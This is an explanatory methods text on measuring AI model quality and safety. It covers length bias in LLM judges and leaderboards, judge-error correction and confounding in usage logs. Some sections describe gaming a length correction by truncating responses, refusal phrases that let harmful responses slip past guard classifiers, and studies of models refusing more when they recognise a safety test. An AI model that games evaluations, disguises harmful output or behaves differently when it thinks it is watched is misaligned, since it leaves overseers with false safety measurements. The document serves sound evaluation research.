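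The judge liked long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their correction starts with a logistic regression:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term compares the general strength of the evaluated model m with that of the baseline b. In the length term, ΔL is the length of m's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so extra words count for less once a response is much longer than the baseline's. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values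 let that difficulty matter more for some models than for others.

After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

If the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's predicted win rate was above 50% only because its responses were longer.

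With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions about length. The correction worked less well for an older GPT-4, whose corrected win rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's responses to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at about the same length. The short responses all lose, so the regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts that they would have done well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected win rate was 25.9%. They then added *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the length coefficient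 φ small unless the data strongly support a large one. The regression attributed more of the poor performance to the model, and the corrected win rate fell to 12.2%.

That is still more than three times the raw figure. The attack works because overlap is poor. The data contain no full-length versions of the truncated responses, so the regression has to extrapolate.

### The controlled direct effect

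Length-controlled AlpacaEval aims to estimate a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of changing the model while holding a mediator at a fixed value. If Y(B, ℓ) is the outcome when model B answers and the response has length ℓ, then

controlled direct effect at ℓ = E[Y(B, ℓ)] − E[Y(A, ℓ)]

The total effect, E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)], compares the models when each writes at its natural length. AlpacaEval instead sets the difference in length to zero, which follows the same idea as choosing one length for every response.

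Sending identical prompts to both models is enough to estimate the total effect. Estimating the controlled direct effect also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both response length and the outcome. This condition is hard to meet. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so comparing answers of equal length can remove some real quality along with the judge's bias. "Set the length to 300 words" is also ambiguous, because a writer can reach 300 words by adding an example or by repeating the introduction.

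The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is the best evidence for the correction, but it is only suggestive, because the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. The human voters could also have been swayed by length, so better agreement with them suggests that the GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than people did. It does not show that length has no value.

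### Matching the lengths in advance

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) objected in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, and that length affects human preferences too, because longer answers usually contain more information. In their alternative, AdapAlpaca, the judge compares each response with a baseline answer from the same length band. GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers in five bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words.

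They tested both methods on GPT-4 with three different instructions, and asked people to judge the same comparisons. The table shows win rates.

| Instruction | People, original references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

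Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled figures with the first column and find errors of 7 to 24 points. This comparison is unfair because the first column records people's judgments of responses of different lengths, whereas the length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal lengths. The third column is a better standard, and the errors against it are 2 to 10 points. AdapAlpaca is closer still, with errors of about one point.

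AdapAlpaca compares a terse model's answers with short references and a wordy model's with long ones, so the two models' scores have different baselines. If the short references are easier to beat, the terse model gains an unfair advantage. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length might change its quality.

### What leaderboards do now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and predicts votes from the difference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style:

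P(A beats B) = logistic[β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k]

Each z_k is the difference between the two responses in one feature, divided by the sum of their values and then standardised. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Dividing by the sum makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more than the gap between 500 and 520. After adjustment for these features, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

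They call the style features confounders, but the features are mediators here too, because the models write the responses. They also acknowledge that the analysis is observational and can't separate length from any real quality that comes with it.

Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But in August 2025 Arena removed it from the default view of its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, another large leaderboard, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

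Style control can eliminate a model's lead. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then collected human votes on the chatbots. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before style control, which left the two almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to separate length from substance. After one chatbot was trained further, its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the longer answers were much more useful or the adjustment undercorrected for very short ones.

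Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusted the rankings from a French government arena for a broader set of features, including vocabulary and sentence structure. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because the raw ranking shows which responses people preferred and the adjusted one shows how much the order depends on presentation.

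### Why length control can hide a safety difference

A refusal may take one sentence, while a harmful answer often runs to several paragraphs, so holding response length fixed partly holds refusal fixed. In an invented example, two models each answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and a response counts as short if it has fewer than 100 words.

| Response length | Model A, harmful | Model B, harmful |
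|---|---|---|
| Short | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| Long | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) | 332 of 1,000 (33.2%) |

B gives more than three times as many harmful answers as A. Both models received the same prompts, so the prompts don't confound the comparison. But the two models have the same harm rate at each response length, and standardising to the pooled mix of 75% short responses gives both a harm rate of 21.5%. A is safer because it refuses more often, which also makes more of its responses short, so adjusting for length removes the whole difference.

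The adjustment could even reverse the ranking. If 300 of B's 400 long responses were harmful instead of 320, B's adjusted rate would be 20.3%, slightly lower than A's, while its actual rate would be 31.2%.

The arithmetic is similar to that in the earlier example, where B received more long prompts. Here, however, the overall rates are the right ones to compare, because length is part of each model's response.

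Adjusting for length does more damage in some datasets than in others. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, studied three collections of safe and unsafe responses, with controls for differences in the prompts. Length alone would identify the safe response in a random pair of one safe and one unsafe response only 53% to 60% of the time. At most 5.1% of the safe responses opened with a refusal phrase, so few of the responses were plain refusals. Adjusting for length would matter less in such data than on a benchmark where models stay safe mainly by refusing.

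Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention words associated with refusal as another possible style feature. Controlling for these words on a leaderboard of user preferences might show how a model would rank if it refused as often as its rivals, but in a safety comparison it would adjust for the outcome being measured.

A tester who wants to control response length can set the same maximum for both models before the test. This changes the estimand to the harm within, say, 500 tokens, but the comparison remains fair because each model can still refuse. Response length also matters if it affects the judge's accuracy, in which case the remedy is to correct the judge's labels.

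### Judge error as a mismeasured outcome

Even with identical prompts and no length adjustment, the tester sees the judge's label and not the true outcome. As before, TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and harmless replies, respectively, that the judge labels harmful. If both rates are the same for the two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

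The paired test in the previous section had 175 harmful answers from A and 140 from B on the same 1,000 prompts. The true rates are 17.5% and 14%, so B is 3.5 points safer. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% for both models, the judge reports

A: 0.80 × 17.5% + 0.05 × 82.5% = 18.1%

B: 0.80 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 15.5%

The difference shrinks to 2.6 points, but B still looks safer.

Now suppose that A often begins a harmful answer with an apology, and that this lowers the judge's TPR for A to 55%:

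A: 0.55 × 17.5% + 0.05 × 82.5% = 13.8%

A now looks 1.8 points safer than B. More prompts would not help, because they would only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Refusal phrases and guard models

This kind of unequal error is realistic. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) studies guard models, which are classifiers that developers use to filter harmful text. A tester might also use them as judges. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In another set, 99.4% of them are. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat a response with a refusal phrase as safe, even when the response also contains harmful content.

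Feng and colleagues added refusal phrases to harmful responses without changing anything else. In one test set, this reduced the share of harmful responses caught by WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, from 67% to 30%. Adding neutral sentences instead changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the responses.

The effect varied widely across the nine guards. Two guards trained on a data set with more varied safe responses, including explanations and offers of alternative help, were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to neutral sentences. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Switching off a small set of internal components in seven of the guards cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary responses.

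Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves, so their figures don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary replies. But some models, such as GPT-5 mini, do apologise while complying. A vulnerable guard would probably make such a model look safer than one that complies without apologising. Keyword scoring makes a cruder version of the same mistake, and would have distorted four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

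### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label a random sample of the replies, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and solve for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. In the example with A's apologies, the formula gives (13.75 − 5)/(55 − 5) = 17.5% for A and (15.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 14% for B, which restores the correct order.

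The tester needs separate error rates for each model. Pooling the human labels for A and B would give an estimated TPR of about 66% for both. The corrected rates would then be 14.3% for A and 17.2% for B, widening the mistaken gap from 1.8 points to 2.9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across models requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. The refusal-phrase results are a good reason to doubt that it does.

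The formula is also unstable when the judge is weak or there are few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, human labellers had found only three titles that didn't exist, too few to estimate one of the judge's error rates. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

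An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of A's replies and find 17% harmful, while the judge flags 13% of the same 200 and 13.75% of all 1,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is the human rate plus the difference between the judge's two rates, or 17 + 0.75 = 17.75%. In practice, the tester chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so λ is near zero when the judge is useless.

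Correcting a judge's scores with human labels resembles augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), with the judge as the outcome model and the human labels as the correction. Because the tester picks the replies to label at random, the chance of labelling each one is known, and a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

With 200 human labels per model in the example, the difference between A and B has a margin of error of about 9 points using the Rogan–Gladen formula, 7 using the human labels alone and 6 using PPI++. These figures ignore the gain from pairing. Even the PPI++ margin is too wide to detect a difference of 3.5 points. With perfect labels for every reply, the paired comparison had a margin of 2.3 points. The tester can reduce the margin by having people label both models' replies to the same prompts.

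Whichever method the tester uses, the interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, did this with a bootstrap. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled the papers, drew new error rates from their estimated distributions and reapplied the Rogan–Gladen formula. It also assumed that error rates measured on pairs that included AI reviews would hold for pairs of human reviews, and acknowledged that this was untested. A tester who reuses last year's error rates for a new model makes a similar assumption.

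*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge that missed most of the faults in customer-service conversations, argues that a measured rate of zero can't put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If such labels show that a judge catches at least a fifth of harmful replies, then no flags in 1,000 replies means that the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, which may still be too high for a model with millions of users.

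In a usage log, the judge's errors may also vary with the prompt's length, format or topic. The analyst should then correct the rates within each group before standardising, which requires human labels from every group. Labellers shouldn't see the name of the model or the judge's verdict, which could sway them. They also need a clear definition of harm, because these corrections treat the human label as the truth.

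## Where unmeasured confounding defeats the adjustment

In the first invented log, adjusting for prompt length turned B from the more harmful model into the safer one. Now suppose that some of the long prompts were already public before the developers trained either model. They might have appeared in a published benchmark or on a website that collects jailbreaks. The log doesn't record which prompts these are, but the long prompts in fact split like this:

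| Long prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | 2 of 40 (5%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| New | 58 of 160 (36.25%) | 144 of 320 (45%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |

B is worse on both kinds of long prompt but looked better on long prompts as a whole, so Simpson's paradox occurs again within the long prompts. It happens because 60% of B's long prompts were public, compared with 20% of A's, and both models handle public prompts much more safely.

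The log contains 520 public long prompts and 480 new ones. Standardising both models to that mix gives these rates on long prompts:

A: 0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × 36.25% = 20%

B: 0.52 × 10% + 0.48 × 45% = 26.8%

The rates on short prompts are still 5% and 4%. With equal shares of short and long prompts, the overall rates are 12.5% for A and 15.4% for B, so the difference between B and A changes from −3.5 to +2.9 points.

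The new difference is +2.9, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +6.2, so the data don't quite establish that A is safer. But the interval from the length-only analysis, −7.3 to +0.3, doesn't contain +2.9, because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts were sampled but not for a feature missing from the adjustment.

Standardisation, regression, weighting, matching and doubly robust estimation all favoured B when they adjusted for length alone. All five assume that there is no hidden confounder, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds. Kireyev makes the same point about the four estimators in the study of refusals and user behaviour. A balance check would also have passed, because half of each model's prompts are long after weighting. It would have missed the imbalance in public prompts because the log doesn't record whether a prompt is public.

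### Severity, intent and prior exposure

Two prompts can match on length, format and topic but differ in how dangerous they are. In the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, changing the target from an ordinary protein to a toxin raised Grok 4.20's refusal rate by 79 percentage points. An analyst who had recorded only "protein design, free text, 150 words" would have treated the two requests as interchangeable.

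The user's determination is even harder to record. In Kireyev's log for GPT-3.5 Turbo, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev matched conversations on text and risk score and found an increase of 7.0 points. When Kireyev allowed matches only between different users, the increase fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. Much of the apparent effect came from persistent people who sent the same request repeatedly. In 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal, the user retried or escalated the request.

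Determination can bias a comparison of the models' own replies if persistent users take a refused request, carefully reworded, to another model.

People also paste public prompts into ordinary chats. One user in the same log submitted a well-known jailbreak and remarked, "I found it from GitHub". If a forum recommends such a prompt for one model, that model will receive more public prompts than the others, as B did in the invented data.

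The invented example assumes that developers have trained their models to resist public prompts. Exposure to a public prompt might also make a model more likely to break the rules. Some models break the rules far more often on a widely published insider-trading scenario than on much shorter versions of it, and a few of these models also break them less often on much longer versions. A simple effect of length wouldn't produce that peak. The peak suggests that those few models saw the scenario in training but doesn't prove it, and outsiders usually can't check the training data.

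Adjusting for a text embedding does little to control for whether a prompt was in the training data, because a public prompt and a close paraphrase of it have similar embeddings even when only the public prompt was in that data.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more cautiously when it recognises a prompt as a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 adversarial requests. A second model checked the reasoning Qwen wrote before each answer for any mention of being tested. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

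Awareness probably doesn't cause the whole 45-point gap between the first and last figures. The requests that look most like safety tests may also be the most blatant, which would make them easier to refuse anyway. Giving every request equal weight narrows the gap to 35 points.

To isolate the effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs without any mention of a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue 50 times. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a remark about testing the model's ability to refuse and one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this difference. Its results section says the remarks about refusing raised compliance, but its discussion says they raised refusals. The discussion's version fits the rest of the paper, but only the size of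 the difference is safe to rely on.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, giving 35 open models 200 harmful requests in different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

On average, telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance at least as much as telling them about a grader, so these averages don't support the paper's claim that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in ordinary use. Perhaps any serious framing makes models more careful. Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. One of these two framings lowered a model's compliance by 44 points, and calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's by 30.

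It is also very hard to measure whether a model recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. A classifier applied to the models' internal activations separated benchmark prompts from real chat messages fairly well, but its scores were nearly unrelated to what the models wrote (correlations below 0.19).

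The classifier may have been detecting layout, as a similar one did in Devbunova's crossed experiment. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use, the best score (with 0.5 as chance) was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts and 0.622 on Devbunova's crossed prompts. An analyst adjusting for test recognition therefore has neither a statement from the model nor a trustworthy internal measure to include in the regression.

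### Benchmarks filtered against one model

A benchmark's creators may remove easy prompts by keeping only those on which some reference model fails. Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, with 50 of those prompts in common. The two models are equally safe on the full pool. If the creators keep only the 100 prompts that A failed, the rate of harmful answers on the finished benchmark is 100% for A and 50% for B.

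The result is correct for those 100 prompts, but the creators chose them because A failed them. If A's replies vary from run to run, some of those failures happened by chance and A will do somewhat better on a retest, though the set is still biased against A. Filtering with a third model, C, creates a milder version of the problem, because models that share C's weaknesses will look worse than the rest.

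Adjusting for length, format and topic can't correct for selecting prompts by the reference model's own answers. The tester needs the unfiltered pool, or should at least leave the reference model out of the ranking. Zhuang and Aranguri similarly selected on a model's behaviour, choosing the 55 requests that had produced the most test awareness, so readers shouldn't treat the share of runs that mentioned a test, about a third, as typical.

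### Confounding or limited relevance

These problems have different consequences in a usage log and in a test where both models get the same prompts:

| Hidden feature | Usage log | Same prompts for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or intent | Confounds if one model's users ask for worse things | No confounding, but the result applies to the benchmark's own mix |
| Prior exposure | Confounds if one model gets more public prompts | No confounding, but the result may not hold for new prompts |
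| Test recognition | Confounds if one model gets more prompts that look like tests | No confounding, but the result may not hold in ordinary use |
| Filtering against a reference model | Seldom arises | No confounding, but the prompts favour models unlike the reference |

Exposure and test recognition depend on the model as well as the prompt. With shared prompts, they are mediators:

model → recognises the prompt → refusal

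If B's developer trained it on a benchmark and A's developer didn't, B's lower harm rate on that benchmark is a real effect of using B, but it is weak evidence of how B handles anything else. In the invented data, a benchmark of only the public prompts would rank the two models correctly on long prompts, but A's measured harm rate would be 5%, about a seventh of its rate on new ones.

### The E-value

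An analyst who can't measure a feature can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst must assume some limit on the hidden feature, because an unlimited one could explain any result. Rosenbaum (2010), in *Design of Observational Studies*, points out that some unobserved variable always accounts for who received which treatment, even if it is only a copy of the treatment.

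Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden feature with two ratios, both calculated among prompts with the same measured features. The first, RR_EU, is how many times as common a value of the feature is among one model's prompts as among the other's. The second, RR_UD, compares harm rates for a single model: the rate at the feature's worst value divided by the rate at its best. If the two models give different ratios, the larger one counts. The feature can then distort a ratio of harm rates by at most

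bounding factor = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The formula holds for any number of hidden features, with any number of values, and allows their effects to differ between the models.

On the invented long prompts, A's harm rate appears to be 30/24 = 1.25 times B's. New prompts make up 80% of A's long prompts and 40% of B's, so RR_EU is 2. A's harm rate is 7.25 times as high on new prompts as on public ones, and B's is 4.5 times as high. RR_UD is the larger of these ratios, 7.25. The bounding factor is 14.5/8.25 = 1.76, so A's true rate could be as low as 1.25/1.76 = 0.71 times B's. The actual ratio is 20/26.8 = 0.75, close to that limit.

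In practice the analyst doesn't know either ratio. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore proposed reporting the E-value, the strength that both ratios would need, if they were equal, to explain the result away completely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the observed risk ratio RR is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. For a difference between two rates, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the ratio of the adjusted rates. After adjustment for length, B's rate was 0.8 times A's. The inverse is 1.25, so

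E-value = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81

VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study with the same ratio, in which breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia. The E-value was 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. They thought a hidden confounder of strength 1.4 was plausible, so they considered the evidence for a causal effect fairly weak. The evidence from the invented log is weaker still, because the interval for its ratio runs from 0.63 to 1.01. That interval includes 1, so its E-value is 1, the lowest possible.

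Either RR_EU or RR_UD can be below 1.81 if the other is large enough. With an RR_EU of 2, for example, RR_UD only needs to be 1.67. In an ordinary log, most requests are harmless and harmless requests almost never produce harmful answers, so the RR_UD for intent is practically unlimited. The bounding factor is then just RR_EU, and a 1.25-fold difference in the share of harmful requests would be enough to explain a ratio of 1.25.

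VanderWeele and Ding add that the E-value means more after a thorough adjustment than after a crude one, because the hidden feature has to act in addition to everything already measured. They also stress that a confounder of the stated strength could explain the result but would not necessarily do so. A rare feature, for example, usually causes less bias than the bound allows.

### Rosenbaum's Γ

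For matched pairs, the usual tool is a number that Rosenbaum called Γ (gamma). It limits how far two prompts that look alike can differ in their odds of going to a particular model. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* gives the condition, which for two matched prompts with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of going to A is

1/Γ ≤ [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] ≤ Γ

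A Γ of 1 means that matching has removed all confounding. The analyst raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant.

Suppose an analyst pairs A's prompts with B's by length and finds 100 pairs with exactly one harmful answer. In 70 of them, the harmful answer is A's. If the choice of model made no difference and Γ were 1, each harmful answer would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split this lopsided would be very unlikely. A hidden feature can raise the chance that a harmful answer comes from A to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.5, that chance is 60%, and the probability of 70 or more from A is about 2.5%. At Γ = 1.6, the probability reaches 5%, the conventional significance threshold.

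The hidden feature in the invented log is much stronger than that. The odds that a long prompt went to B were 12 to 1 (480 to 40) if it was public and 2 to 1 (320 to 160) if it was new, so Γ, the ratio of these odds, is 6.

Kireyev applies the method with refusal as the treatment. He considers a Γ of 3 or more strong and a Γ below 1.5 only suggestive. Six of the 13 main combinations of model and log reach 3, and the highest value is 6.34, for the first GPT-4. But three of the six reach 3 only when Kireyev matches prompts on their risk score alone, which can pair unrelated requests.

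One of those three is GPT-4o-mini in general traffic. Matching on the risk score gave an effect of −13.1 points and a Γ of 4.94. Adding prompt text to the matching reduced the effect to −1.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate was −1.0, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prompt text was probably a strong enough confounder to overturn a result with a Γ of nearly 5. Kireyev could discover this only because the log contained the text. A feature missing from the log could confound the other estimates as strongly without anybody noticing.

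### Omitted-variable bounds

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, work with linear regression, where leaving out a feature shifts the estimate by a simple product:

bias = impact × imbalance

The impact is the difference in outcome between prompts with and without the feature, for the same model and measured features. The imbalance is how much more common the feature is among B's prompts than among A's, after accounting for the measured features.

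A linear regression of harm on model and length gives the familiar −3.5 points for the invented log. Public prompts have an impact of −33.3 points. Their imbalance is 20 points, the average of 0 among short prompts and 40 among long ones. The bias is −33.3 × 0.20 = −6.7 points, and removing it gives +3.2. (Standardising gave +2.9, because it lets the gap between the models vary with the kind of prompt.)

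Impact and imbalance are awkward for features without a natural unit, or for several features acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the bias with a *partial R²*, the share of the variation left over by the measured features that the hidden one explains:

|bias| = SE × √[df × R²_Y × R²_T / (1 − R²_T)]

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of prompts. R²_Y is the hidden feature's partial R² with the outcome once the regression also accounts for the model. R²_T is the hidden feature's partial R² with the choice of model.

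They summarise the result in a *robustness value*, the level that both partial R² values would have to reach to bring the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = |t| / √df

In the invented log, t = −1.83 and df = 1,997, so f is 0.041 and the robustness value is 4.0%. The public-prompt feature explains 5.1% of the remaining variation in the choice of model and 11.2% of the remaining variation in harm. Both exceed 4.0%, so the feature is strong enough to reduce the estimated difference between the models to zero. A hidden feature that explained *all* the remaining variation in harm would need to explain only 0.17% of the remaining variation in the choice of model to do the same.

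More data wouldn't make the result more robust to unmeasured confounding. In a log ten times as large with the same rates, t would be about −5.8, which is highly significant, but f and the robustness value would stay the same.

Analysts often judge whether 4% is a lot by comparing it with the influence of a feature they measured. Length explains 36% of the choice of model in the invented log, seven times as much as the public-prompt feature, so a confounder with a small fraction of length's influence on the choice could overturn the result. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that such informal comparisons can mislead, because the missing confounder distorts the measured features' apparent strength, and they derive formal bounds to use instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the measured features are correlated with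 the hidden one. Such correlation is likely for prompts, and in the invented log every hidden public prompt was long.

### Negative controls and placebo tests

A negative control is a comparison for which the analyst already knows the true difference, usually zero. For a usage log, the analyst could send all the stored prompts to a third model, C. C's replies can't depend on whether A or B originally received the prompt, so after adjustment for length, C should have the same harm rate on A's prompts as on B's.

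Suppose C gives harmful answers to 5% of the public long prompts and 40% of the new ones. Its rate is then 33% on A's long prompts and 19% on B's, and the analyst can tell from the 14-point gap that the two sets still differ. But if C's developer trained it before the prompts became public, C might give harmful answers to 30% of both kinds. The gap would then be zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that adjusting for length was enough. This control detects a hidden feature only if the feature affects C in roughly the way it affects A and B. The control is mainly useful when A or B is no longer available, because otherwise the analyst can send every prompt to both.

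Another option is to compare results from users of two names for the same model, such as a dated version and a "latest" label. Any adjusted difference must come from the prompts, the settings or chance. A difference of zero would be encouraging, but the users of two labels may be much more alike than the users of two companies' models.

Placebo tests that shuffle the model labels, like those in Galeras, are weaker. Shuffling breaks every link to the model, including the hidden feature's, so the invented log would pass whether or not the analyst knew about the public prompts. It would also pass a test that adds a column of random numbers.

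As a negative control in their framing experiment, Nayan and colleagues ran 120 harmless prompts with identical text under each condition. Compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and 0.83 at most. The largest difference is a single prompt, so random variation in the testing software can't explain the framing effects. The control can't show why the framings worked, because the control prompts contained no framing. Adding a neutral sentence of equal length would have tested whether any extra text has a similar effect.

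Researchers sometimes rely too heavily on placebo tests. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence* compares two prostate cancer drugs and reports an average Γ of only 1.14 across 26 significant effects, meaning that an unmeasured variable that changed the odds of treatment by 14% could undo a typical result. The paper advises caution but concludes that the potential bias must be small, partly because its placebo regressions found no effect. That would follow only if the regressions were precise enough to detect a bias of that size. More generally, Cinelli and Hazlett say that passing placebo and balance tests doesn't rule out confounding, because the confounders of concern are variables nobody observed.

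### When the bounds still support a conclusion

Still, a hidden feature cannot explain every result. The classic counterexample comes from the dispute over smoking, in which the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some constitutional trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) credits a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues with defeating this idea. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, a trait that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and raise the risk at least ninefold. Ding and VanderWeele's formula is stricter and requires at least one of the two ratios to reach 17.5.

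Language models can differ by more than that. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate was about 100 times Llama-3-8B's. An adjusted ratio that large in a usage log would have an E-value of around 200.

Knowing how prompts reach the models can also help bound the bias, since the bounding factor is never larger than RR_EU. Cinelli and Hazlett argue this way in a study of violence in Darfur. Within a village, attackers knew almost nothing about their targets except gender, so a hidden trait is unlikely to predict injury better than gender does. A company that knows its router's rules could make a similar argument.

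But most comparisons of interest involve models with much closer scores, and experiments have found prompt features with large effects. The last two columns below give the largest ratio between two models' scores that a feature of the measured strength could explain away, calculated from the bounding factor, if the feature were 1.5 or 3 times as common among one model's prompts as among the other's.

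| Feature | Ratio of rates | 1.5 times as common | 3 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a safety test (refusals, Qwen3-32B) | 2.3 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Original wording instead of an indirect question (harmful answers, DeepSeek-V3) | 2.8 | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| Toxin or regulated organism instead of an ordinary protein (refusals, Grok 4.20) | 27 | 1.47 | 2.79 |

Even at the smaller imbalance, either the second or the third feature would be enough to explain the 1.25 ratio in the invented log. Several features could also act together. On these figures, an adjusted ratio below about 1.5 is weak evidence that two models differ. A ratio above 3 is much harder to attribute to a hidden feature, because that feature would have to be more than three times as common among one model's prompts as among the other's.

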